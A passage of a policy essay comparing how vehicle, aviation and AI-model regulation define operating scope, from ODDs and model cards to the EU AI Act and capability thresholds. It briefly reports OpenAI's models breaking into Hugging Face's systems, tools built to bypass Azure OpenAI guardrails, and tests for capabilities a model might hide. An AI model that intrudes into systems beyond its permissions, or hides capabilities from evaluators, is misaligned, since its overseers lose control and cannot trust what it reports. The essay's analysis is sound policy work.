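The manufacturer must then present a safety case showing that it has identified and reduced the hazards, that it has validated the system sufficiently for its intended scope, and that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The declared conditions therefore determine much of what the evidence has to cover. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Authorities assess whether the simulations are credible and may ask for demonstrations or further tests.

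Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles in service, investigate safety-related events, report them to the authorities and use what they learn to revise their hazard analysis. Each vehicle must store safety data from its automated driving.

Manufacturers can monitor safety without waiting for crashes. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research to the UN group on measures of risky driving, using data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A manufacturer could track a measure like this separately for rain, darkness or heavy traffic to learn which part of the ODD needs more testing.

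The rules are less exact about how safe the car must be. A co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Sidley found no numerical performance requirements in the draft. The general standard is a "competent and careful human driver", which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation criticises because nobody has defined that driver in measurable terms. An authority could therefore know exactly how much rain a safety claim covers but have no agreed figure for an acceptable crash rate in that rain.

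The adopted rules on leaving the ODD also need work, because they appear to leave important parts of the handover unclear. A vehicle that cannot continue safely should reach a state the rules call a "mitigated risk condition". In a paper for the October meeting, Britain listed open questions about that condition, including what should happen to a driving feature after the car leaves its ODD and what the car should record. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed that the system keep safe control until the handover is complete, and that it bring the car to a mitigated risk condition if the driver has too little time to take over.

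Another British paper found that Regulation No. 185 contains requirements with no specific provision for assessing them. A manufacturer would still have to meet such a requirement, but two authorities might check it differently, or one might not check it at all.

The drafters have not agreed on a common taxonomy for describing ODDs either. In May 2026 they listed it among the subjects the original texts did not address, and ODD description was still on their work list in September. A successor group will first meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. Guidance on interpreting the rules should arrive sooner, and the forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The draft guidance includes advice on defining an ODD, and GlobalAutoRegs'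 *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a compromise on the draft's wording about operation outside an ODD.

The carmakers doubt that the UN needs to add more detail, since ISO 34503 already specifies how to describe an ODD. That standard would solve much of the problem if everyone used it. But as long as each manufacturer can choose its own categories, one may declare "light rain" while another gives an hourly rainfall rate, and an authority will struggle to compare them.

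### Two domains in aviation

In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "operational domain" for the conditions for the whole AI-based system and "ODD" for the conditions for the part trained on data. The car industry usually puts both into one ODD.

A hypothetical landing aid finds the runway in a camera image. Its operational domain might allow approaches to paved runways by day with at least 5 kilometres of visibility. Pilots and air-traffic controllers understand those terms, but the trained model receives only pixels, so its ODD might specify the camera's angle to the runway, the brightness of the image and the runway's size within it. A dirty lens could take the model outside its ODD even on a clear day. Conventional software could detect the poor image and stop the rest of the system from using the model's output.

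EASA's guidance describes an ODD by the distribution of its parameters as well as their ranges. If nearly all of a model's training images were taken at midday and a few at dusk, the range alone would make the coverage look better than it was. The distribution would show how few images were taken at dusk.

The system's operational domain has to be consistent with the model's ODD. If the operational domain allows an approach that produces images outside the model's ODD, the system's safety claim goes beyond the evidence for the model. Researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, found that developers lack guidance on how to link the two. An aviation engineer can write "visibility of at least 5 kilometres" from experience, but working out what that implies for the pixels in an image may take a separate study.

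In January 2026, Christensen, Köster and colleagues proposed a method for deriving an ODD from existing data. Normally, experts write the conditions first, and engineers then collect data to match. The new method uses mathematical functions called kernels, each of which typically has its highest value at a recorded data point and falls with distance from it. Combining many kernels gives a map with high values where the data are dense and low values where they are sparse, and the developer can treat the high areas as the domain. The researchers tested the method on simulated data and on a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

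A domain derived from data can exclude combinations of conditions that a table of separate limits would allow. The aircraft data might include high speeds and low altitudes but hardly any flights that combine the two. A table with one range for speed and another for altitude would still include that combination.

The method is limited as evidence of safety because its data cover the conditions in which aircraft have flown, which may differ from those in which the system works well. A common situation will fall inside the domain even if the system performs badly in it. The developer also has to choose how far each kernel reaches, and a generous choice will include conditions for which nobody has collected data. The method can keep a declaration close to the available data, but the developer still needs to test the system's performance. Under proposals to write ODDs for language models, developers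 would also have the difficult task of deciding which properties of a conversation to measure.

### Why the most exact duties are outside the AI Act

The AI Act mostly does not apply directly to vehicles and aircraft. Under Article 2, its detailed requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to products covered by certain sector laws, including those on vehicle approval and civil aviation. The Act instead amends those laws to require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when writing new rules under them. The 2026 amendment moved machinery towards a similar arrangement.

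EASA responded to the Act in November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and ways for companies to show that they meet them. The notice puts the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data and human oversight, into terms that aviation engineers and inspectors can use. The framework is general, and EASA planned a second proposal to apply it to particular areas of aviation.

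The European Union already has type-approval rules for the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles, so a company that wants to sell a driverless shuttle in Europe will find its most specific duties about operating conditions in vehicle law. The ranking company has no such sector law, so it has only the AI Act's general wording to follow.

This division has a practical explanation. Vehicle and aviation authorities had approved products for decades before AI arrived, and they employ engineers who can question a claimed stopping distance. They also regulate a much narrower range of products than the AI Act, which could not have included a table of conditions for every use.

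### The manufacturer still chooses the conditions

An obvious objection is that a manufacturer chooses its ODD just as a provider chooses its intended purpose. A carmaker could limit its ODD to dry motorways in daylight, claim an excellent safety record in those conditions and leave drivers to manage in all others.

Excluding a condition demands more of the carmaker than this suggests. If it excludes rain, it must build a car that detects rain and responds safely when a shower begins. A narrower domain also means the car will leave it more often, and every exit requires a safe handover or stop. This argument holds only for systems that have to manage their own exits. It is much weaker for driver assistance, as drivers showed by using Tesla's Autopilot outside the conditions it was meant for.

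The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues in its comments that manufacturers also have a strong incentive to define an ODD precisely, because a loose definition increases the validation they must do. That is true if somebody checks the validation, but the Alliance maintains that no jurisdiction yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth envisaged in the UN draft. Without that check, a manufacturer could declare a wide domain, advertise it and test only part of it.

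Regulators can also set the main operating conditions themselves, as they did in UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier set of rules for automated lane keeping. In the text that MarkLines reproduces, the system could operate only on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic, initially at up to 60 km/h. A manufacturer could not get approval under that regulation for a lane-keeping system on city streets, however it described its ODD. The newer rules have to cover everything from motorway features to city taxis, so they give manufacturers more freedom.

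An ODD may also grow after approval. The carmakers want to make incremental changes without full recertification, which is reasonable if a company adds a mapped road of a familiar type. But twenty small additions could produce a domain that no authority has assessed as a whole. The authority would need to review the total change since its last full assessment as well as the latest addition.

The manufacturer's choice of which conditions to list is harder to check than its choice of limits. An inspector can test whether the car copes with 5 millimetres of rain an hour, because the declaration gives that limit. If the manufacturer never considered low sun shining into the cameras, the inspector has no limit to test and must think of the problem independently. Under a common taxonomy, the manufacturer would have to address glare under its own heading, even if only to exclude it.

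## The view that scope statements are information for users

A carmaker can build a car that detects heavy rain and stops safely. A developer that lets anyone download its language model has much less control, because other people decide what to connect the model to and may never tell the developer. Supporters of the documentation view conclude that the developer should describe what it built, what it tested and where it knows the model fails, and that whoever deploys the model should judge whether it suits the job.

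Electronics companies already work this way, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. The maker of a component publishes a datasheet showing how the component performs under different test conditions. An engineer who puts the component into a toy or a pacemaker reads the datasheet and takes responsibility for the finished product. The maker could never test the component in every product that might contain it.

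The argument is most persuasive where the deployer knows more than the developer. The developer of the language model inside the ranking tool has never seen the CVs, the job descriptions or the recruiters' habits, but the ranking company has. If the model's developer had to approve every use in advance, it would need to learn about recruitment in dozens of countries or forbid this use.

Developers may also write more honestly when a statement commits them to little. A company that expects to be sued over every sentence has a reason to write "suitable for business use" and leave out that it tested the model only in English. Google DeepMind gives a similar justification in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), where it hopes that information about intended uses will help other developers build more responsible applications.

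### The original model card

Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards after Joy Buolamwini and other researchers showed that commercial face-recognition systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. Those errors became known only after companies had put the systems into use.

The proposed card has three fields for scope. Under primary intended uses, the developer explains whether it intended the model for general or specific tasks, such as recognising plants worldwide or only in the Pacific Northwest. The field for primary intended users might name hobbyists or businesses, which gives readers some idea of the range of inputs the model can handle. Under out-of-scope uses, the developer lists technologies that people might confuse with the model and related settings in which they might try it, and where possible recommends a better model for those settings.

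Developers may define the intended uses as broadly or narrowly as they like, but the rest of the card should reflect that choice. The metrics should follow from the intended use, and the test data should cover both typical and difficult cases. For a model intended for one workplace, Mitchell and colleagues suggest one test set that matches the workforce and another with people from outside it, such as children and the elderly. The card should also list the factors likely to affect performance and those the developer tested, and explain any difference between the two lists. An honest explanation will reveal much of the gap between the developer's declared scope and its evaluation conditions.

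Their sample card describes a smile detector intended for uses such as finding smiling photos, particularly for younger audiences. They ruled out emotion detection because their annotators had judged only physical appearance. They tested the model on photographs of celebrities, which they described as a basic proof of concept. When it labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. A reader who wanted to sort family photographs could learn from the card that the model might do badly on older men, and that nobody had tested it on ordinary snapshots.

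Mitchell and colleagues proposed no means of enforcement. They wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creators, and they doubted that standardisation would prevent misleading cards in the near term. They also recommended third-party audits. They hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to pursue remedies, but the right to a remedy would have to come from elsewhere, such as a contract or a statute.

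### How Hugging Face changed the fields

Hugging Face runs the leading platform for sharing AI models, and its *Annotated Model Card Template* has shaped thousands of model cards. The template divides intended use into "Direct Use", which covers the model as it comes, and "Downstream Use", which covers the model after further training or inside a larger application. The ranking tool would be a downstream use. The "Downstream Use" field is optional, so the model's developer could leave out the information the ranking company most needs.

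The template's out-of-scope field is for listing foreseeable misuses of the model and what users ought not to do with it. This is close to the AI Act's concept of foreseeable misuse, but without the Act's duty to evaluate the risk. The template also describes misuse as use "in a way it will not work for", which leaves out an important kind of misuse, where the model works well for a harmful purpose, such as when a fraudster uses a speech model to clone somebody's voice.

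Hugging Face suggests that a project organiser write the model card's section on uses, with help on exclusions from someone such as a lawyer or an ethicist, while the engineer who trained the model supplies the test results. Ideally they choose the test data and metrics together, so they can notice when an intended use has no test. The template keeps licence terms out of the section on uses, which separates the developer's advice from its enforceable conditions. The card is optional, according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*.

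Some model cards may soon have no human author. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* describes a method in which a language model fills in the card, including the primary purposes for which the developer created the model being documented. The card might summarise the available documents well, but a purpose inferred by software is weak evidence of what the developer intended.

### Three documents from 2026

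Microsoft's *Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision-15B* (2026) is the model card for a small, publicly downloadable model that reads text and images. The largest developers usually publish system cards, which are longer reports on a model and its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days later.

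| Document | Intended uses or users | Excluded uses | Tests that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's model card | "Scientific and mathematical reasoning over visual inputs" and "computer-use agent" tasks | Decisions on housing, employment or credit "without further assessments and additional debiasing techniques"; medical diagnoses, legal advice and financial planning | Both intended uses have tests; none of the excluded uses listed here does |
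| Anthropic's system card | Fable 5.1 for "general use"; Mythos 5.1 for "vetted individuals and organizations" | Left to a separate Usage Policy, which "details prohibited uses of our models" | Harmful requests in areas that the policy covers |
| OpenAI's system card | Broad release, with stricter rules for users under 18 | Responses and actions "disallowed according to our safety policies" | Difficult requests in the areas those policies cover; separate tests for users under 18 |

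Microsoft's tests fit the model's intended uses well. The model scored 75.2% on MathVista, a set of math problems with images, and 88.2% on ScreenSpot-V2, a test of finding buttons and other elements on a screen. Microsoft provides much less evidence for the exclusions. It warns that the model may perform worse in languages other than English, but gives no comparison between languages. Its safety tests found defects in 1.4% of cases with text and 4.5% of cases with images, but they covered harmful content such as hate speech, not hiring or lending.

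Anthropic and OpenAI concentrate on whether a model refuses what their policies forbid. Anthropic reports that its model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. The system card also covers tests of legal and healthcare tasks, but its table of contents lists no section on intended use. A law firm could learn the model's score on a legal benchmark, but a score alone is not a claim that the model is fit for legal work.

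OpenAI built its main safety tests from difficult real conversations that its earlier models had handled poorly. It cautions that the error rates do not represent average use, and it ran the tests without the safeguards its products add to the model. The results are useful for comparing models, but they give a customer no estimate of how often the finished product will fail.

OpenAI's tests for users under 18 come closer to matching a declared condition. The company sets stricter rules for these users on six subjects, including eating disorders and age-restricted goods, and tested the model on all six with the extra protections switched on. A school could compare the rules with the test results, though those results also come from hard cases.

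The difference between Microsoft's card and the other two partly reflects how the companies distribute their models. Anthropic and OpenAI run theirs as services, so they can block forbidden requests and have a reason to test whether the block works. Microsoft cannot supervise a copy of its model on somebody else's computer. But a refusal test measures whether a model will help a criminal, which is little evidence of whether it ranks CVs fairly.

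Google's documents are looser. *Gemma 4 31B*, Google DeepMind's card for another downloadable model, lists uses from poems and marketing copy to language lessons, which the company describes as "not comprehensive". It has no separate list of excluded uses. The published scores are mainly for mathematics, coding and exam questions, but they include a medical benchmark although medicine is not among the listed uses. The scores also come from a version with extra training to follow instructions, so they don't measure the basic version that can be downloaded from the same page.

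Even a well-written limitation is of little help if users can't find it. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) published a card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that helps robots understand their surroundings. The card refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for the model's known limitations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) in turn refers them to the card for Gemini 3 Flash. A robot builder therefore has to consult three documents, and the last is about an older model that doesn't have the problems particular to robots.

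### What developers document

If scope statements are only information, their value depends on whether developers supply them and whether anybody uses them. The largest study, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), analysed all 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face as of October 2022, so it describes practice just before the release of ChatGPT. More than half of the platform's models had no card, but those with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

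| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had made the model but not how well it worked. About 85% of cards had no evaluation section, so readers usually had nothing to compare with the stated uses. Among the cards with a section on uses, 58.2% described what the model was for, while only 8.1% mentioned improper or out-of-scope uses. Hugging Face's research with users had found that the sections on uses and limitations were the hardest to write.

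Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which one of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending an average of 40 minutes on each. The team compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as a control group. In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change. In the other batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the control group, though the American Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect.

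The experiment suggests that a card may attract users, which gives developers a commercial reason to write one. It provides no evidence that users read the exclusions or kept to them. A study of what people built with a model after its developer added an exclusion could support the documentation view more directly.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics in more than 90% but out-of-scope uses in roughly 60%. It and the earlier study used different samples and methods, so the gap between their figures is a poor measure of progress.

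Disclosure has declined among the largest companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores major developers out of 100, and their average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The companies generally disclosed evaluations, but gave limited detail about methods, made few results reproducible and involved few outsiders. A deployer needs detail about methods to judge whether a test resembles its own situation. The researchers suspect that big companies want to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

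### When a statement becomes binding

Outside the AI Act, a scope statement gains legal force mainly when a developer puts it in a usage policy that customers accept, includes it in the model's licence, or makes it as a public claim whose truth can be tested under consumer-protection law.

| Form | Whom it binds | Who can act on it | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The customer | The developer | Suspending access; damages for breach of contract |
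| Licence with use restrictions | Anyone who uses the model under the licence | The developer | Ending the licence; a court order to stop; damages |
| Public claim | The developer | A regulator and, in some countries, customers | An order to stop the claim; sometimes fines or refunds |

Usage policies can be very broad. Microsoft's *AI Code of Conduct* applies to customers, users and the applications they build, and it prohibits use "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". That wording gives Microsoft wide discretion to act against a customer, but the customer learns little from it about where the service works reliably. If a tool wrongly rejected a job applicant, the applicant would usually have no claim under the policy, because the contract is between Microsoft and its customer. There is a separate dispute about whether such a policy can change a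 system's legal class under the AI Act.

A developer can also pursue people it has no contract with. Microsoft sued a group it accuses of making tools to bypass the safety guardrails of its Azure OpenAI Service. It based the case on American statutes covering computer misuse, copyright, trademarks and racketeering, and on Virginia tort law. It asked for damages and a court order. Any damages would go to Microsoft, not to people harmed by the misuse.

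For a downloadable model, the licence matters more, because the developer usually has no customer account to close. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) let people use and modify a model but prohibit a list of uses, and require anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which covered earlier Gemma models, similarly incorporate a list of prohibited uses, and they reserve Google's right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". Google could restrict use of a service it hosts, but restricting use of a copy on a private computer would be much harder. It would have to discover the breach, then identify the user and perhaps sue in another country. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so a claim against somebody who never accepted the licence could fail.

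Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no list of prohibited uses. Microsoft released its Phi model under the similarly permissive MIT licence and states in the model card that nothing in the card restricts that licence. A company could therefore use the Phi model to rank job applicants, skip the further assessments that Microsoft calls for, and still comply with the licence. Between the company and Microsoft, the exclusion is only advice, though employment and data-protection law would still apply to the company.

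A developer can also withdraw a model without going to court. In September 2025 Microsoft removed the code for VibeVoice-TTS, a speech generator, from its public repository after finding uses "inconsistent with the stated intent". Withdrawal is quick, but it does not remove copies people have already downloaded, and it takes the tool away from new users who would have used it as intended.

Unlike these tools, consumer-protection law can bind the developer. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that make deceptive claims. If the ranking company advertised its tool for "any role, in any language" after testing it only on Irish software jobs, a regulator could ask what evidence supported the claim. The law works best on claims specific enough to be proved false. In the Gemini 3.5 Flash card, Google DeepMind describes the model as well suited to users whose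 needs include "multi-week enterprise processes", and a regulator would struggle to say what result would disprove that.

This protection also has gaps. The EU's main rules on misleading commercial practices cover sales to consumers, so an employer that bought the ranking tool would rely mostly on its contract. A rejected applicant has bought nothing, so they would have neither those rules nor a contract to rely on.

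### Exclusions without tests or safeguards

Critics of the documentation view argue that an exclusion with no test or safeguard behind it only moves responsibility to somebody else. *Building Trust* (2024), which proposes standard model cards, comes close to making this the purpose of the exclusion. It recommends a "Scope" field for known problems that the producer has no intention or ability to fix, so that people who find them know not to report them. For a language model with no protections, for example, the field would exclude prompt injections, which are malicious instructions that an attacker hides in text the model reads.

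Defenders can reply that the notice is valuable because buyers who read it can choose another model or add a filter. Without it, they may discover the weakness during an attack. Defenders can also object that requiring a matching test for every exclusion would bring back the burden that the documentation view was meant to avoid. Microsoft, for example, does not need to run a clinical trial before it advises against using a small model for diagnosis.

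But the notice helps only if it gives the reason for the exclusion. Users cannot tell from Microsoft's warning about employment decisions whether Microsoft found bias or never looked for it. If Microsoft had found that the model favoured men, the ranking company should probably choose another model. If nobody had checked, the ranking company could run its own test, perhaps by swapping the names on otherwise identical CVs.

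Microsoft's page for an earlier model, *Phi-4-Reasoning*, is clearer on this point. Microsoft begins the out-of-scope section by stating that the model "is designed and tested for math reasoning only", so deployers know they have no evidence about other uses. But on the same page Microsoft recommends the model for general-purpose applications that need "reasoning and logic", a much wider use than it tested.

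A developer could fix much of this with little work by stating whether each excluded use failed a test, was not tested or is forbidden on principle. It already has that information, and writing a whole card took 40 minutes on average in the experiment by Liang and colleagues. For a forbidden use, a developer that hosts its own model can also add a safeguard, as Anthropic does when it blocks some requests about biology and cybersecurity in Fable 5.1.

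Even with better labels, companies could still pass responsibility down the chain. Microsoft tells the ranking company to make further assessments, and the ranking company tells employers that a recruiter must read every application. An employer with 2,000 applications and one recruiter may neither assess the system nor read every application, and each company above it can point to a sentence in its documents. The datasheet comparison also fails here. An engineer who ignores a component's limits will probably end up with a broken product, but an employer that ignores a warning about bias saves time, and the harm falls on an applicant who has never seen the model card.

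## The view that general-purpose models have no purpose that can limit a safety claim

The language model inside the ranking tool can also write software, translate contracts, explain chemistry and look for weaknesses in a computer network. Its developer did not build it for recruitment. Sceptics of declared scope conclude that such a model has no purpose that could limit a safety claim. They argue that the harm it can do depends on its capabilities, so the developer's claim must cover everything those capabilities make possible, including uses not listed in any document.

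A machine's shape restricts what people do with it, but people can give a language model a different job by typing a different request, and a fraudster is unlikely to consult the developer's list of intended uses. The developer's stated purpose may also exclude almost nothing, as with Anthropic's offer of Fable 5.1 for "general use".

A model with no outside users may have no instructions or sales material in which its developer could declare a purpose, and it can still do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's technical report gave the broadest confirmed role to a research model that the company used only internally.

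A claim about capability also applies to more users than a claim about use. A finding that a model behaves well for recruiters covers only recruiters. But if skilled and thorough testers with good tools and plenty of time cannot get the model to help with a crucial step in making a pathogen, no other user will get that help either, whether a teacher, a novelist or a terrorist.

### How the AI Act met general-purpose models

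The Commission's April 2021 proposal classed most systems by their intended purpose and had no category for a general-purpose model. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, added general-purpose systems in the position it adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023), in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, explained why the old categories did not fit general-purpose systems. The professional user decides what to do with such a system, whatever the provider intended. If the high-risk duties began only when that user chose a high-risk use, they would come too late to improve the training data, and any bias in the model would spread into every application built on it. Applying the duties whenever a high-risk use was possible would make every general-purpose system high-risk, and the law would over-regulate.

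The Council's draft also let a provider avoid the high-risk rules by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions. Helberger and Diakopoulos thought this left providers with almost no incentive to consider safety from the start. But the draft required the exclusion to be in good faith and denied the exemption to a provider with good reason to expect misuse. The provider of a chatbot that millions of people use for all kinds of tasks would have struggled to qualify for the exemption, though an authority would have had to prove what the provider knew.

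Other scholars described the same mismatch. Claire Boine and David Rolnick compared the Act's treatment of general-purpose systems to fitting a square peg into a round hole. Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer, in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), objected that a provider would have to analyse and manage the risks of every possible high-risk use of its model, which only the largest companies could attempt. They wanted the law to focus on specific high-risk applications, set minimum standards for all large models, and require companies along the supply chain to cooperate.

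Helberger and Diakopoulos preferred to treat general-purpose AI as a "general-risk" category with its own duties. They also suggested that providers of very large models should regularly look for and reduce risks to society, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest online platforms. Like Hacker, Engel and Mauer, they accept that the provider cannot foresee every use. Hacker, Engel and Mauer would therefore wait until somebody chooses a use, while Helberger and Diakopoulos would place more duties on the provider before then.

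The definition changed during the negotiations. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes the Council's version and a later one from Parliament. The Council's version covered a system "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions", so whether a system qualified still depended on the provider's intention. Parliament's version covered a system that people could adapt to many applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed". The final definition, in AGORA's copy of the Act, depends on what the model can do and does not mention the provider's intention.

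Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* presents this history as a success because the legislators noticed a large change in the technology and revised the law before they passed it. That is a fair account of the negotiations, but the legislators adapted the law by accepting much of the sceptics' argument. They kept intended purpose for finished systems and wrote a separate chapter for models that barely uses the concept. The Commission has been able to enforce that chapter only since 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

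### What the chapter on models requires

The Act defines intended purpose only for AI systems, and the chapter on general-purpose models never uses the term. The nearest equivalent is in the annexes, which list the documents a provider must prepare. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) requires "the tasks that the model is intended to perform", the kinds of AI system that can include it, and the acceptable-use policies that apply. *Annex XII* requires the same information for downstream providers, companies that build the model into their own systems.

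| Provision | Who receives the information | Declared scope | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53 with Annex XI, Section 1 (all models) | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Intended tasks, suitable kinds of system, acceptable-use policies | The testing process and the results |
| Article 53 with Annex XII (all models) | Downstream providers | The same | No test results on the list, but enough information to understand capabilities and limitations |
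| Annex XI, Section 2 (models with systemic risk) | The same authorities | Nothing further | Evaluation strategies, criteria, metrics and results; any adversarial testing |
| Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | A duty to act more than to document | No reference to intended tasks | State-of-the-art evaluation and adversarial testing for systemic risks |

A provider must therefore describe its model's intended tasks and, under Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act, record its testing process and results, but no provision requires the tests to cover those tasks. The developer of the model in the ranking tool could list "comparing documents" as an intended task and report results only for mathematics and coding. Under Article 9, by contrast, the ranking company will have to test its finished system against thresholds suited to its intended purpose.

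The ranking company may also learn less than the authorities do. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that a model's provider must give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enough information to comply with the Act. A provider could argue that a general description meets this duty without any scores. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the duty unless their model has systemic risk, so a company that builds on a small open model may have to do most of the testing itself.

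Acceptable-use policies are the main place where a general-purpose model still has a stated purpose. Helberger and Diakopoulos predicted that contracts would define the purpose of general-purpose systems, and they recommended that regulators check whether the terms were fair and adequate. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* reports that the most advanced corporate customers already examine these policies when they negotiate licences. A lawyer at Clifford Chance told the publication that the Act contains very little about contracts between providers and deployers. The provider must hand over its policy, but the chapter sets no standard for what the policy should allow. There is a separate dispute over how a policy affects whether a general-purpose system counts as high-risk.

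The stricter duties in Article 55 depend on systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society. This definition still includes foreseeability, but it does not require misuse. Under Article 55, the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it, whether or not the provider forbids that use.

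The duty may even apply to a model that nobody outside the company uses. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume the Act exempts models they keep in-house. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) partly supports this. It treats a model as placed on the market if the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but it does not cover models with systemic risk.

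The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* states that the Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. The Commission is reviewing this threshold. Training compute is easy to check, but capabilities can grow even when it doesn't increase. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and found that the company's progress had sped up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If other developers also get more capability from each operation, a dangerous model could stay below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model on other grounds once it has identified it.

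The chapter can also fail to cover a dangerous model whose abilities are too narrow. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that releasing ESM3, a large model that generates proteins, could make it easier to develop biological weapons, and that the provider should have to consider measures such as restricting access. But Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models, and the Commission's non-binding guidelines use the ability to generate language as a criterion. The paper concludes that the current rules do not seem to cover ESM3. If a model's danger comes from its capability, it is hard to justify limiting the duty to general-purpose models, and the sceptics' own argument would extend it to specialised models too.

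### Risk scenarios and tests in the Code of Practice

Article 55 leaves much of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

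The chapter begins with harms, four of which a signatory must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The signatory must also look for other systemic risks. For each risk it identifies, it must write scenarios of how the model could cause the harm.

One scenario might describe a small group with university training in biology who use the model for several weeks, with web access, to get past a difficult step in growing a virus. This can partly serve as a declared purpose because it specifies users, tools and a task, so testers know whose skills to imitate, which software to connect and how long to keep trying. The developer does not have to intend this use, and would forbid it.

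Under the code, tests should bring out as much of the model's capability as possible, including any that the model might hide. In deliberate misuse scenarios, the testers' methods should match what realistic attackers could do. The tests should also match the expected context of use, with equivalent tools and surrounding software. Signatories have to consider whether the results reliably indicate behaviour outside the test. So the sceptics also need to specify conditions, although theirs include an attacker's resources as well as an ordinary customer's.

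A signatory reports the results to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally before it puts the model on the market. The report explains how the company expects people to use the model, how it ran the evaluations, and why it considers the risk acceptable. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use these samples to check whether a test resembled the scenario behind it, which they could not tell from a score alone.

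The report must also set out the foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold, which might include the release of a new tool that lets the model run laboratory equipment. In the rules for general-purpose models, these conditions are the closest equivalent to the exit conditions of an ODD. A signatory must update the report when something seriously undermines the justification, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models. Customers see much less of the report than the AI Office does, because the code requires a public summary only where one would help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

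### Capability thresholds in developers' own frameworks

Leading developers had published safety frameworks based on capability before the Act's chapter took effect. A capability threshold describes something a model might become able to do, and the developer plans stronger safeguards for when it can. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open up new routes. A model reaches High for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. In these definitions, OpenAI does not mention what it sells the model for.

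In November 2026 OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and the High threshold in two other areas, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It was the first model OpenAI had released that met the High threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI responded with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Meeting these thresholds changed the safety claim OpenAI had to make, from arguing that the model was unable to cause the harm to arguing that something would prevent it from doing so.

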